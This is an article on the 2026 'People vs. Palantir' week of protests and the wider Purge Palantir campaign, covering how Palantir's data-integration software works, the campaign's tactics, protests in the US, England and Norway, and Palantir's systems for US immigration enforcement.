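# The "Purge Palantir" week of action of September–October 2026

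## Palantir, its software and the campaign against it

Palantir Technologies is a US software company whose products join an organisation's separate data sets so that staff and AI models can search, analyse and act on them. Armies, police forces, hospitals, banks and manufacturers use its software. In the last days of September 2026, activist groups in several countries protested against the company and asked universities, pension funds, hospitals and other institutions to end their contracts with it or sell its shares. The protests grew out of a longer US campaign, Purge Palantir, which has run under that name since 2025. Its organisers object above all to Palantir's work for armed forces, particularly Israel's, and for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants.

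Alex Karp, the chief executive, founded Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others, according to Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. Thiel is its chairman. The Colorado Sun (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings as co-founders. Palantir received early money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, according to the host of a podcast hostile to the company, in The Nerd Reich's *How to Purge Palantir*. The company's name comes from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Palantir turned to business customers in 2009, when the bank JPMorgan Chase bought its software to detect fraud, according to Built In's *Inside Palantir*. It listed its shares in 2020.

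Governments still supply about half of Palantir's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $2.313 billion, including $1.168 billion from commercial customers, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. The other $1.145 billion came from governments. US government customers paid $953 million of that, by Gerut's figures, so other governments paid roughly $190 million, or a twelfth of total revenue.

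### How the software works

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalled that Palantir had designed its first product for customers whose data was already in order. The customers all claimed that theirs was, but it turned out to be "a complete mess". Palantir therefore developed a data integration product, which it had not originally planned to sell. Until then, integration had been a consulting job that could take years.

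Palantir now sells its software in several forms. Gotham is for military, intelligence and police users, and Foundry is for companies and public services. AIP connects large language models to a customer's data. Palantir does not build these models itself; as The Information points out, its software works on top of other companies' AI.

A hypothetical hospital shows the effect of joining data from separate systems. The hospital has three systems, bought years apart. The bed system shows 27 patients in Ward 4's 28 beds. The discharge records show that five of those patients should go home by four o'clock. The staffing system shows four nurses on the evening shift, and hospital policy allows each nurse six patients. A bed manager who looks only at the bed system sees one free bed, and one who also checks the discharge records expects six. With all three systems, the manager can see that the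 ward has room for only two new patients that evening, because four nurses can look after 24 patients and 22 will still be there.

Before software can produce that "two" automatically, someone has to establish that all three systems refer to the same ward. Engineers, often Palantir's own, connect each system and map its entries onto a shared model of the hospital, known in the trade as an ontology. "W4" in one database and "Ward 4 East" in another become a single ward, linked to its beds, the patients in them and their expected discharge times.

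The hospital then sets access rights on the model. A ward sister sees the names and diagnoses of her own patients. The bed manager sees that a bed will come free at four, but not the patient's diagnosis, and a finance analyst sees only counts. Rights can also cover actions. For example, the bed manager might be allowed to reserve a bed, and the software then writes the reservation back into the bed system.

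AIP adds a language model that is subject to the same access rights. The bed manager asks which wards can take patients this evening. The model retrieves the data on beds, discharges and shifts that the manager is allowed to see and drafts an answer, which may include a proposal to borrow a nurse from Ward 6. The manager accepts or rejects the proposal.

Errors lower down carry through to the top. BTW Media identifies two such errors, outdated permissions and badly mapped sources, as the main technical risk, because they do more damage the more authority a platform encodes. If nobody withdraws the ward sister's access when she changes jobs, the language model will keep answering her questions using records she should no longer see.

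The same method would work for an enforcement agent using addresses, vehicle records and immigration files instead of a bed manager using data on beds. This is why the campaigners treat a hospital's contract and ICE's contract as one subject.

They also make two claims about the software that seem to conflict but can both be true. Two organisers told Constanze and Vorkul, in *Palantir is really toxic*, an interview for the German site netzpolitik.org, that Palantir is very hard to remove once its specialists have connected its system to a customer's other systems. João Paulo Connolly, the organising director of the labour and community group Working Partnerships USA, told The Nerd Reich that the software is replaceable and that other suppliers offer much the same. A competitor might match every function in the hospital example, but the hospital would still have to pay somebody to do the mapping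 again.

### Whose data it is

Palantir's standing answer to critics is that the data belongs to its customers. Executives told Fortune (2020) that the company integrates customers' data but does not own, store, share or sell it. The company's privacy statement, Palantir (2025), describes it as a "data processor" that follows instructions from customers, who decide what personal data to use and how. Palantir does collect data for itself about people who visit its websites, offices and events, as most companies do. The way it deploys its software supports its claim to some degree. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* describes a business built on deploying software inside customers' own infrastructure, in some cases on systems with no outside connection.

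This is a good answer to the charge that Palantir hoards people's records or trades in them. Campaigners sometimes make that charge, or something very like it. Purge Palantir's home page, *Palantir is building tools for mass surveillance*, describes the company as "vacuuming up our data". Jacinta González, head of programmes at the campaign group MediaJustice and one of the most prominent organisers, is more careful. González told The Nerd Reich that "Palantir is not creating that data" but working out how to process it and put it in one place.

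But the complaint is mostly about putting the data in one place, and who owns it has little bearing on that. In June 2025 members of Congress wrote to Karp that Palantir was helping the US tax authority, the IRS, build a searchable "mega-database" of tax and other records, according to *Right-Wing Aligned Tech Company Is Assisting Trump in Likely Mass Violations*, from Senator Markey's office. The letter, which the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published, warned that a master database of taxpayer records, open to other agencies, may violate tax privacy laws. The government already held all those records, so any legal problem lay in pooling them. Palantir says such questions are for the customer, whose instructions it follows "in line with applicable laws".

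*Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), an essay on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and then from the state to private firms. A ministry can own all its data and still be unable to work without the company that integrated it.

Palantir can fairly say that the data it processes is not its own, but it chooses its customers, partly on political grounds, and sends engineers to build what they ask for. Its defence is harder to use because it does not present itself as a neutral supplier. In its 2020 filing to go public, the company declared that it "has chosen sides", Fortune reported. In April 2026 it posted a 22-point political manifesto, which DW's *Palantir* (2026) described as going well beyond ordinary corporate communication.

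### From #NoTechForICE to Purge Palantir

The campaign began over Palantir's choice of customer. During Donald Trump's first term, organisers at Mijente, a Latino and immigrant rights group, noticed that ICE was arresting people in sanctuary cities, apparently using city and county records, even though such cities limit their cooperation with the agency. Mijente's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s Impact on Deportations* (2025) recounts how the group traced the flow of information to technology companies and data brokers and launched #NoTechForICE in response. Brit + Co reported that Mijente protested outside Palantir's office in Palo Alto, California, on 31 July 2018 over the company's ICE contract.

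The campaign's founding document, a report called *Who's Behind ICE?*, came out that October. Mijente, the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project commissioned it from the research firm Empower LLC, according to *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows* (Corbett, 2018). The researchers used contracting records, congressional testimony and agreements between agencies. They singled out Amazon, which provided most of ICE's cloud services, and Palantir, which provided its case management, according to *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* (Axios, 2018). Palantir was then one of the campaign's several targets.

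In August 2019, 60 Palantir employees signed a petition calling for an end to the company's ICE contracts, according to *Purge Palantir*, the campaign page of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker peace and social justice organisation. Palantir had about 2,400 employees a year later, so the signatories were perhaps one in 40 of its staff. More than 1,200 students at 17 US universities pledged not to work for the company.

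Trump's second term revived the campaign, with Palantir at its centre. Organisers told Constanze and Vorkul that this was because Karp had insisted in the first term that Palantir would not assist the part of ICE that picks people up for deportation, but that limit had gone by 2025. In June 2025 a climate justice group, Planet Over Profit, blocked the entrances to Palantir's New York offices and disrupted one of the company's recruiting events in San Francisco.

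On 14 July 2025 protesters gathered at Palantir offices in five US cities under the slogan Purge Palantir. About 200 people stopped traffic in Palo Alto. In Seattle nearly 100 activists from Jewish Voice for Peace, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, filled the lobby and blocked the lifts, according to Truthout's *Organizers Are Demanding Palantir Drop Contracts With ICE and Israeli Military*. Protesters in Denver marched from the state capitol to what was then the company's headquarters, where eight blocked the entrance. Davis Vanguard's *Protests Target Palantir’s and Thiel’s Role in ICE Deportations and Military Targeting* reported 22 people at a "die-in" in Washington and more than 60 protesters in New York, where police arrested four.

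The crowds were small for a national day of action, but they came from movements that seldom share a target. In Democracy Now!'s *Purge Palantir*, a Palestinian American protester in New York talked about the bombing of children in Gaza, and another protester there, from a group that opposes police repression, talked about tools that Palantir had refined using New York police data. In Seattle, organisers used the day to launch a campaign for Washington State's investment board to sell its Palantir shares, an early use of what later became the main tactic against the company.

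AFSC now leads the coalition, though it did not start it. Its campaign strategist Kenny Morris wrote in AFSC's *What is Palantir?* (2026) that it had "joined a collective" of immigrant rights groups, Palestine solidarity organisations, environmental justice advocates and unions. AFSC, Mijente and Jewish Voice for Peace run workshops for local organisers with the Boycott National Committee, part of the Palestinian-led movement for boycott, divestment and sanctions against Israel (BDS). Unions became much more active in the campaign in 2026. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has more than 225,000 members. Its *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* reports that hundreds of them stopped traffic in eight cities on 27 August 2026. The Service Employees International Union, also one of the country's largest unions, announced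 its own campaign at about the same time.

### Methods

Palantir does not sell to consumers, so they cannot boycott it. The organisers told Constanze and Vorkul that about half its revenue came from the US federal government, which they saw little chance of influencing under Trump. They thought pressure could work on its other customers, companies and foreign governments, and had the most hope for Europe. The third-quarter figures support the focus on other customers more than the hope for Europe. US government customers supplied 41 per cent of revenue, and all foreign governments together only 8 per cent. Companies, most of them American, supplied most of the revenue from outside the US government.

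As a first step, AFSC's researchers set out to identify Palantir's customers. They sent 83 public records requests in two months and searched press releases, company presentations and tax filings, then published the results as a map on 11 February 2026. In *New map reveals Palantir ties with health systems and universities* (2026), AFSC named Johns Hopkins University and Rutgers among the institutions whose ties to Palantir had gone largely unreported, and the California teachers' pension fund and South Korea's National Pension Service among the investors. The map also covers utility companies, the campuses where Palantir recruits and politicians who have taken money from its executives. Campaigners can use it to choose targets, but it is incomplete. AFSC warns in *Find Palantir near you* that many investors are missing, along with a significant number of clients in weapons manufacturing,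 immigration enforcement and finance.

A form next to the map sends letters to the chief executives of companies that use Palantir. Connolly told The Nerd Reich that supporters can write to every such company in their state, and singled out well-known brands, including Ferrari, the tractor maker John Deere and the arcade chain Dave & Buster's. Local groups make the same demand of city councils, hospital boards and universities.

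AFSC keeps a dated list of the decisions that followed, under the heading "Activism Wins". The list is a useful record of what campaigners wanted and when they got it, but it is weaker evidence that campaigning caused the decisions. Some entries give another reason. The entry on a London police contract, which the mayor blocked in May 2026, cites a breach of procurement rules. The cause of Palantir's move from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026 is also unclear. AFSC's *Palantir moves From Denver to Miami After mounting public pressure* treats the move as a retreat, while Caplin News' *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida* attributes it to legislative challenges as well as protests.

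Politicians acted fastest. In early 2026 Purge Palantir launched a database, the Palantir Payroll, which adds up donations to members of Congress from the company's political action committee and from anyone who names Palantir as their employer in federal election filings. Much of the total is therefore individuals' own money, though The Colorado Sun found that most of what went to two Colorado Democrats, Representative Jason Crow ($59,700) and Senator John Hickenlooper ($51,507), came from current or former senior leaders of the company. After the newspaper called to ask about the database, both men promised tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups. Neither had taken Palantir-linked money since March 2025. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois had given away $29,300 in December 2025, before the database existed. Ro Khanna of California pledged to refuse such donations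 and gave away about $49,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Reject Palantir Donations, Citing Surveillance*.

These gestures cost Palantir nothing directly, since the donors had already given the money and most of it went to charities. The organisers' aim is political. Connolly argues that the company's business depends on political favour, so it loses a little protection when a politician refuses to be associated with its money. When an immigrant rights group pressed New Jersey Democrats over the donations they had received, neither Palantir nor the offices of Senators Cory Booker and Andy Kim replied to Janoski's questions for *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir*.

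## What happened in the week of action

The week of action lasted three days, from Tuesday 29 September to Thursday 1 October 2026. The committee of Palestinian organisations that leads the BDS movement set those dates on 1 September in its call to action, *People vs. Palantir*. Some participants count four days because there was an online rally on Monday 28 September. The biggest street protests took place on the last two days. Nurses marched through San Francisco on Wednesday, and health workers and campaigners gathered outside hospitals across England on Thursday.

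### Dates, name and organisers

Some accounts start the week on Saturday 26 September, but neither the call nor the invitation to the online rally mentions anything that weekend. Hammond's *The Purge Palantir Campaign* (2026), a guide that the Columbus Free Press in Ohio ran on 28 September, lists no event for it either. The only near match is a meeting on digital self-government in Norway on 27 September. Attac Norge's *Global aksjonsuke mot Palantir* (2026), the event page for a protest in Oslo, also advertises this meeting, but as a separate event.

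The organisers called the week "People vs. Palantir". Supporters of the older Purge Palantir campaign had already planned a week of action under that name in the spring. *Week of Action* (2026), an invitation on the organising site Action Network, asked them to join an online planning call on 14 May and opened with an appeal to US taxpayers about money spent on surveillance and on ICE. The organisers aimed the September call to action at a wider audience and mentioned ICE and Israel's war in Gaza in the same sentence.

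Several organisations ran the week. The BDS committee wrote the call, offered a toolkit and registered local actions. National Nurses United (NNU) hosted the online rally. Both belong to the AFSC-led Purge Palantir coalition, whose members also include United Methodists for Kairos Response, according to Hammond. AFSC's clearest contribution was research. The call directs readers to AFSC's profile of Palantir and to a briefing by Medact, a British organisation of health workers.

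The week of action overlapped with the US campaign but was not the same thing. On the day of the online rally, Hammond asked readers in Ohio to write to the chief executives of Palantir's customers and to phone the head of HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, but did not ask them to attend a protest.

### The demands

The call demands that organisations end contracts and partnerships with Palantir and divest from it. It addresses public institutions, trade unions, universities, pension and investment funds, companies, hospitals and other health care providers, "among others". The invitation to the online rally, National Nurses United's *People vs. Palantir* (2026), repeats both demands but leaves out trade unions and all investment funds except pension funds. The demand to divest can apply to unions because some have savings to invest. AFSC records that a union of graduate employees at the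 University of Michigan approved a new investment policy in September 2024, with 90 per cent in favour, and switched to funds that exclude Palantir and several other companies.

Both demands in the call are based on the charge that Palantir "knowingly and persistently" fails to meet its obligations under international law, which would make it unfit for any public contract. Palantir maintains that it follows its customers' instructions within the law.

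Few institutions could meet both demands, because a pension fund that owns Palantir shares usually has no contract with the company to cancel, and a public hospital that uses its software generally has no shares to sell. So local organisers adapted the demands. In England they asked politicians to "back the break clause", which lets the government end Palantir's £330 million NHS contract early, in February 2027. Amnesty International UK also wanted the integrated care boards that plan and pay for local services to refuse the software, along with individual hospital trusts, which could do so without waiting for the government.

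Through *The Palantir Pledge*, Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties, unions and movements, also wanted to use the same three days to get elected representatives to sign a pledge. Signatories, from city councillors to ministers, commit to removing Palantir from the state and adopting ethical rules for procurement and investment. The pledge addresses politicians, whereas the BDS call mostly addresses managers and trustees.

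### The online rally and the San Francisco march

NNU billed the event on 28 September as a "kickoff call and digital rally", with speakers from several countries describing the actions to come. It offered the registration page in English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Korean. The page lists the start time as 9 a.m. Pacific, noon Eastern, 5 p.m. in Britain and "1:00 p.m. UTC". The UTC time is three hours too early and was probably meant for Brazil, where the rally would have started at 1 p.m.

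On 30 September nurses dressed in red marched from the San Francisco Marriott Marquis along Market and Sansome Streets to the ICE building at 630 Sansome. They set off at about 2 p.m., according to Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026), behind a truck with a sign that read "Palantir tracks, ICE attacks!" Some carried red umbrellas with eyes on them, to show that nurses were watching the company. The California Nurses Association/National Nurses Organizing Committee, an NNU affiliate, organised the march while holding its annual convention at the hotel, so most of the marchers were already in town.

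Police escorted the march, which made it tamer than NNU's road-blocking protests of 27 August. It targeted both ICE and hospitals. The route ended at ICE, and *Nurses rally in San Francisco against Palantir’s work with ICE* (Barton, 2026), a report for the public radio station KALW, described the march as a protest about immigration enforcement. The nurses who spoke to Gazetteer SF talked at least as much about their hospitals. Several feared that Palantir would collect sensitive patient data, including citizenship status, and pass it to immigration agencies, though the company says it does not share customers' data. Many did not know whether their own hospital used the software, but they expected most hospitals to have it soon.

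Gazetteer SF covered the march as a union event and did not mention the global week, but sympathisers connected the two. US Democratic Socialists (2026) posted a video of the march on Substack the next day under the "People vs. Palantir" name. Within a few days it had 2,353 likes, more than the highest estimate of the number of marchers.

### Hospitals across England

Thursday 1 October was the busiest day. People protested at 45 locations in more than 30 cities around the UK, according to TechRadar's *Hands off our NHS data*. The Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper report *NHS England must end its £330 million Palantir contract* (2026) lists the organisers as local Amnesty groups, Medact, Keep Our NHS Public, Health Workers for a Free Palestine, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign and We Own It, which campaigns for public ownership. In London the day led up to a rally outside Palantir's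 office in Soho Square.

Campaigners outside the Royal London Hospital in east London wanted the trust that runs it, Barts Health NHS Trust, to stop using Palantir's products, pass the public's concerns on to NHS England and support the break clause. Barts has used a Palantir application to schedule its operating theatres since late 2023, according to *Healthcare workers across London protest Palantir in the NHS* (Stein, 2026). More than 500 staff and patients signed a petition in 2025 against adopting the Federated Data Platform, the data system that Palantir supplies to the NHS in England, and by May 2026 more than 2,000 east London residents had formally objected to the company's presence in the NHS.

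In Lewisham, in the south-east of the city, the campaign group Save Lewisham Hospital complained that the local trust had signed up to the platform and was using additional Palantir software. The borough's mayor, Liam Shrivastava, posed with a "People vs Palantir" sign beside Samantha Gardiner, a nurse and the council's cabinet member for health. Gardiner had told a council meeting on 23 September that the ruling Greens opposed any use of Palantir's technology in the NHS or other public services. The council does not run the hospital, so this was only political support.

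The trust's position was less settled at the Whittington Hospital in north London. Two weeks before the protest, Foot (2026) wrote in the Islington Tribune article *Comic vs tech giant outside the Whit* that its managers were "said to be uneasy" about installing the software, without giving a source. Speakers at the protest included the local MP, Jeremy Corbyn, and Andy Bain, president of Islington Trades Unions Council. Shirley Franklin of the Defend the Whittington Hospital Coalition told the same newspaper, "You can't trust Palantir with our data" (Reid, 2026, *Stop tech giants grabbing our health records, says protest at hospital’s door*).

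Elsewhere, hospitals and health centres were mainly convenient places to meet patients and staff. Protesters in Truro, in Cornwall, handed out leaflets at a health centre, but their choice of site had nothing to do with the actions of the local trusts, according to *Activists take on NHS in hopes to end Palantir Contract* (Mumrick, 2026). One protester, Jennifer Forbes, who chairs the left-wing Your Party, wanted Cornwall Council to speak up, arguing that councils have some influence over the integrated care boards. She also worried about health data being sold, which Palantir says it does not do. In Sheffield, No Palantir In NHS S Yorkshire (2026) announced a 90-minute gathering outside the Royal Hallamshire Hospital, followed by an evening of writing letters to MPs, with food.

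The protesters' message varied by place. In Bristol, outside the Royal Infirmary, the placards were about the NHS and its data, and passing drivers sounded their horns in support. In London, the Workers Revolutionary Party reported loud chants about Palestine and Zionism, and a counter-protest by what it called "a group of Zionists". Police formed a line along the pavement, and as the crowd grew, the anti-Palantir protesters crossed the road for more space. The party's newspaper also printed, without comment, one protester's complaint that the NHS had "employed Zionists" to run it. Amnesty's campaign combined the two subjects, arguing that a company that works for the Israeli military and ICE should have no place in the health service, however well it looks after the data.

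Pickard-Whitehead (2026), in *Protesters demand ‘No Palantir in our NHS’ as Amnesty steps up campaign*, dates both Amnesty's day of action and the Whittington protest to 8 October rather than 1 October. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Foot's preview had announced the protest for 1 October and TechRadar's reporter was at the Bristol protest that day. The error may come from the Islington Tribune, which wrote "last Thursday" in an issue dated Friday 9 October.

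### Oslo, Latin America and Australia

Attac is an international network that campaigns for democratic control of finance and, in Norway, of digital technology. Its Norwegian branch, Attac Norge, planned an hour-long protest outside the customs service in Oslo on the afternoon of 1 October, with music and Gandalf costumes, a joke about the Tolkien origin of Palantir's name. Attac Norge lists three Norwegian public bodies as having agreements with Palantir: the customs service, the police and the armed forces. It asked supporters to sign a petition to remove the company from the public sector altogether. Its announcement is good evidence of the plan but doesn't show how many people attended.

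By 18 September, the organisers in Oslo had taken the idea from a protest in Argentina and posted a video of it. The Argentine protest was therefore part of the wider campaign, not the week of action.

There is little evidence of protests in Latin America or Australia during the week itself. The Workers Revolutionary Party describes the English protests as coordinated with campaigners in North and South America, Europe and Australia, but names no city outside Britain. The BDS call mentions the same regions as places where Palantir does business. Progressive International published its pledge in Spanish and Portuguese and gives border control in Ecuador as one of its reasons. Campaigns were active in both regions in the months before. AFSC credits activists with the decision by Brazil's national education fund in July to stop using Palantir's software, and with the decision by the Australian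 supermarket chain Coles in September not to renew its contract. Neither decision is evidence of a protest between 29 September and 1 October.

### How many people came

Estimates of the San Francisco crowd differ most, and the highest comes from the organiser.

| Place and date | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 30 September | "Hundreds" | Gazetteer SF's reporter |
| San Francisco, 30 September | More than 1,000 | KALW, in the caption to Barton's report |
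| San Francisco, 30 September | 1,500 | Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the union's president, to Gazetteer SF |
| Palantir's London office, 1 October | "Hundreds" | TechRadar |
| St Thomas' Hospital, London, 1 October | More than 100 | Workers Revolutionary Party |
| Bristol Royal Infirmary, 1 October | About 50 | TechRadar's reporter |
| Truro Health Centre, week of 1 October | About 10 | Mumrick |

Gutierrez Vo arrived at 1,500 by assuming, or observing, that nearly everyone at the convention had joined in, so the figure is as much an estimate of the convention's attendance as of the march. KALW's caption describes a crowd that filled the street and pavement. Around 1,000 fits the evidence best, with 1,500 as an upper limit. Even the lower estimate of "hundreds" would probably make the march larger than any of the Purge Palantir protests of July 2025. Much of the growth was due to the nurses' union,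 which could bring members from a whole convention to a protest in the middle of a working week.

The protests in England were more notable for their number than their size. If the 44 locations other than Palantir's office each drew between 10 and 50 people, as Truro and Bristol did, their combined turnout was between 440 and 2,200. The Soho Square rally adds several hundred more. This estimate is rough, because St Thomas' drew more than 100 people, and some protesters probably went from a London hospital to the rally and would be counted twice. But it suggests a national turnout in the low thousands at most, for a campaign with groups in over 30 cities. Those groups may matter more to a hospital trust than the total turnout, because they can return to its board meeting every month.

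### Who reported it

General news coverage was mostly local. Gazetteer SF and KALW reported on the San Francisco march, and the Islington Tribune reported on the Whittington protest. But TechRadar, a technology site with an international readership, treated the English protests as a national story.

Much of the other coverage came from participants or from outlets that share their politics. The Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper supports the cause, and Left Foot Forward, which published Pickard-Whitehead's article, calls itself progressive. mudseye (2026), an account on the social network UpScrolled, posted video of the Soho Square rally with the tags "resistance" and "freepalestine". It was sometimes hard to tell reporters from participants. Salamander News, a community site in London, illustrated Stein's report with photographs of the Royal London protest. They are credited to Jonathan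 Purcell, apparently the same person the article quotes as deputy leader of the Green group on Tower Hamlets council.

These accounts are good evidence that the protests took place and of what people said there, but they are less reliable about Palantir itself. Mumrick names Peter Thiel as the company's chief executive instead of Alex Karp, and Hammond places its headquarters in Tampa instead of the Miami area.

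They also give only one side. Gazetteer SF, Stein, Mumrick and Pickard-Whitehead quote no reply to the protests from Palantir or a hospital. None mentions having asked for one, so we can't infer that the company or the hospitals refused to comment. The closest thing to an institution's answer is a response Barts gave its critics before the week began, which Stein links to on a website for freedom of information requests. The campaigners outside the Royal London dismissed that response as "minimal and tokenistic".

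## Immigration enforcement: what Palantir does for ICE

Palantir helps ICE find people to deport. ICE has two main law enforcement arms. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates smuggling, drug trafficking and other cross-border crime, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests, detains and deports immigrants. Palantir says it worked only for HSI under previous administrations. In its letter to Amnesty International of 24 July 2025, it confirmed that its latest expansion "does include work that directly serves ERO's mission". The dispute is now about how far the software determines whom ICE arrests, whether ICE may lawfully use the data in it, and how much blame Palantir deserves as a supplier.

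### FALCON and the case files

FALCON, the older system, was for analysis. HSI staff loaded records from other databases into it and searched for connections, such as those among the people and businesses in a complex criminal case, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. Until 2022, officers also used a FALCON phone app to follow the locations of agents and targets during an operation and to look up names, vehicles and passport details, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

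ICE also used FALCON to process tips from the public. Palantir now supplies a program that uses generative AI to summarise, sort and translate tips, as Feng and Stanley (2026) explain in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

Investigative Case Management (ICM) holds the official record of ICE's investigations. Palantir has run it since 2014, and it uses the company's Gotham software, according to HigherGov's *Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) Investigative Case Management (ICM)* (2022). From a case file, an agent can search data from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the system that monitors foreign students. The results can include a person's schooling, relatives, employer, phone records, biometric traits and home address, according to Feng and Stanley. ICM also covers US citizens,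 because ICE can investigate them for crimes.

ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) made the case for a $49.9 million ICM order without full competition. The current order began in September 2022, after a tender that drew one bid, and can run until September 2027. HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, shows that the current order's maximum value rose from $95.9 million to $159.4 million by September 2025. The campaign's count, in No Tech for ICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), is $176.5 million, with more than $86 million added since April 2025.

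### ImmigrationOS

Two awards of about $30 million each for ImmigrationOS probably explain most of that increase. ICE ordered the system in April 2025 as an addition to ICM. It wanted software to help it select and apprehend people according to its priorities, track in "near real-time" who was leaving the country voluntarily, and manage each case from identification to removal. The notice, which HigherGov reproduces, set a deadline of 25 September for a prototype.

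According to ExecutiveGov, ICE awarded Palantir a second contract on that date to support the system, which ERO was already using. The support contract was worth $29,898,236, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*.

ImmigrationOS's data sources are less clear than its functions. No Tech for ICE says that it combines Social Security files, tax data and licence plate readings, but ICE named no sources when it described what it needed. Another phrase from the April 2025 contract records, "complete target analysis of known populations", alarmed privacy lawyers. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticised the contract's "intentionally vague corporate-speak phrasing" in EPIC's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* (2025).

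ICE justified buying ImmigrationOS without competition by saying that the need was urgent and only Palantir could meet it. This conflicts with the campaigners' claim that other suppliers offer much the same. ICE's reasoning may also be circular. In *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) warn that if Palantir is the only practical supplier because ICE already depends on it, each purchase becomes the excuse for the next.

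The purchases have continued. In January 2026 ICE announced plans to modernise ICM and its analytics through another sole-source contract, according to Sweetspot's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)* (2026). In February DHS signed a five-year agreement that lets its agencies buy up to $1 billion of Palantir software without a separate competition each time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B* (2026). DHS pays only for what its agencies order. In October, a week after the protests, Kimery's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026) reported that ICE had cancelled a competition for its visa vetting system and would move the work to Palantir.

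### ELITE: from a record to an arrest

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is an app that deportation officers have on their phones. Much of what the public knows about it comes from a leaked user guide, which Cox (2026) describes in detail in *USA*, an extract from an investigation by the news site 404 Media. The app went live on 7 June 2025, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, its entry in DHS's public inventory of AI systems.

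In a hypothetical case, a man has a final order of removal and an old conviction for drink-driving. His arrest record is a scanned page with an address in the text. A large language model finds the address and puts it into a standard form. According to the DHS inventory, ELITE uses language models only for this kind of extraction. The system has two more addresses for him, one from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and one from CLEAR, probably the commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells under that name.

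ELITE gives each address a "confidence score" out of 100, based on its source and age. Suppose the recent HHS address scores 98.95 and the arrest-record address 77.25, the two example scores in the guide. An officer opens a map, filters it by criminal record and draws a shape around a few streets, and 40 people appear. The officer selects the man and sees his name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number, and address with its source and score. The officer adds him to a list. A supervisor approves the list, and a team goes to the address, checks his identity and arrests him.

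People make each decision in this sequence, but they choose from what the software shows them. If the team arrives and the man has moved, it still has a map of 39 other people. Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026) reports that Matthew Elliston, a senior ICE official, told a trade show in May 2026 that the system can show nearby potential targets, which lets agents make more arrests during an operation.

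The score may also be less exact than it looks. If 77.25 were a true probability, about 23 in every 100 addresses with that score would be wrong. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on ELITE's accuracy, so nobody outside ICE and Palantir can say how reliable the score is.

### Looking for people or for places

Palantir and ICE officers describe the use of the ELITE app differently. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of "specific individuals", such as people with final orders of removal or serious criminal charges. It denied that the app's purpose was to find places where many people might be detained.

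But an ICE officer testified in a case about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas, according to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*. The map counts anyone with an "immigration nexus", which Feng and Stanley say means anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised US citizens. The EFF pointed out in its answer to Palantir that the leaked guide also tells users to switch off filters in "Special Operations" so that the map shows every target in the set.

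Palantir may be right about the purpose, but sworn testimony from a user is better evidence of what happens in the field. Elliston's other remarks are consistent with that testimony. Agents now have a list of 20 million people on their iPhones, according to Here & Now's *How Palantir tech is helping ICE agents find people to arrest* (2026), and a list that long must include far more people than serious criminals.

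Elliston also said that ICE's success rate in locating targets had risen from about 27 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and that work which used to take hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. These are an official's remarks at a sales event, as reported by attendees, and they may overstate how well the product works. They are also hard to reconcile with DHS's description of ELITE as a minor aid.

DHS first presumed that ELITE was a "high-impact" AI system, then decided that it was not, on the grounds that it only tidies addresses and officers check the results. The decision exempts ELITE from federal rules on managing the risks of AI. ICE has not published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although the law requires one, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). DHS did publish one for FALCON, whose users had to complete training before they could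 log in.

ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer who joined during the agency's hiring surge said new recruits could use it before passing their background checks.

### How Medicaid data reached ICE and Palantir

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 the federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), signed an agreement that would let ICE receive the personal data of nearly 80 million patients, according to Fortune (2026). More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued.

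In December, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in California allowed part of the plan. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that CMS could give ICE the home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status of people without lawful status in the states that had sued. The transfers could resume on 6 January 2026 (Garsd and Inskeep, *ICE can use Medicaid data to find people without legal status*, 2026).

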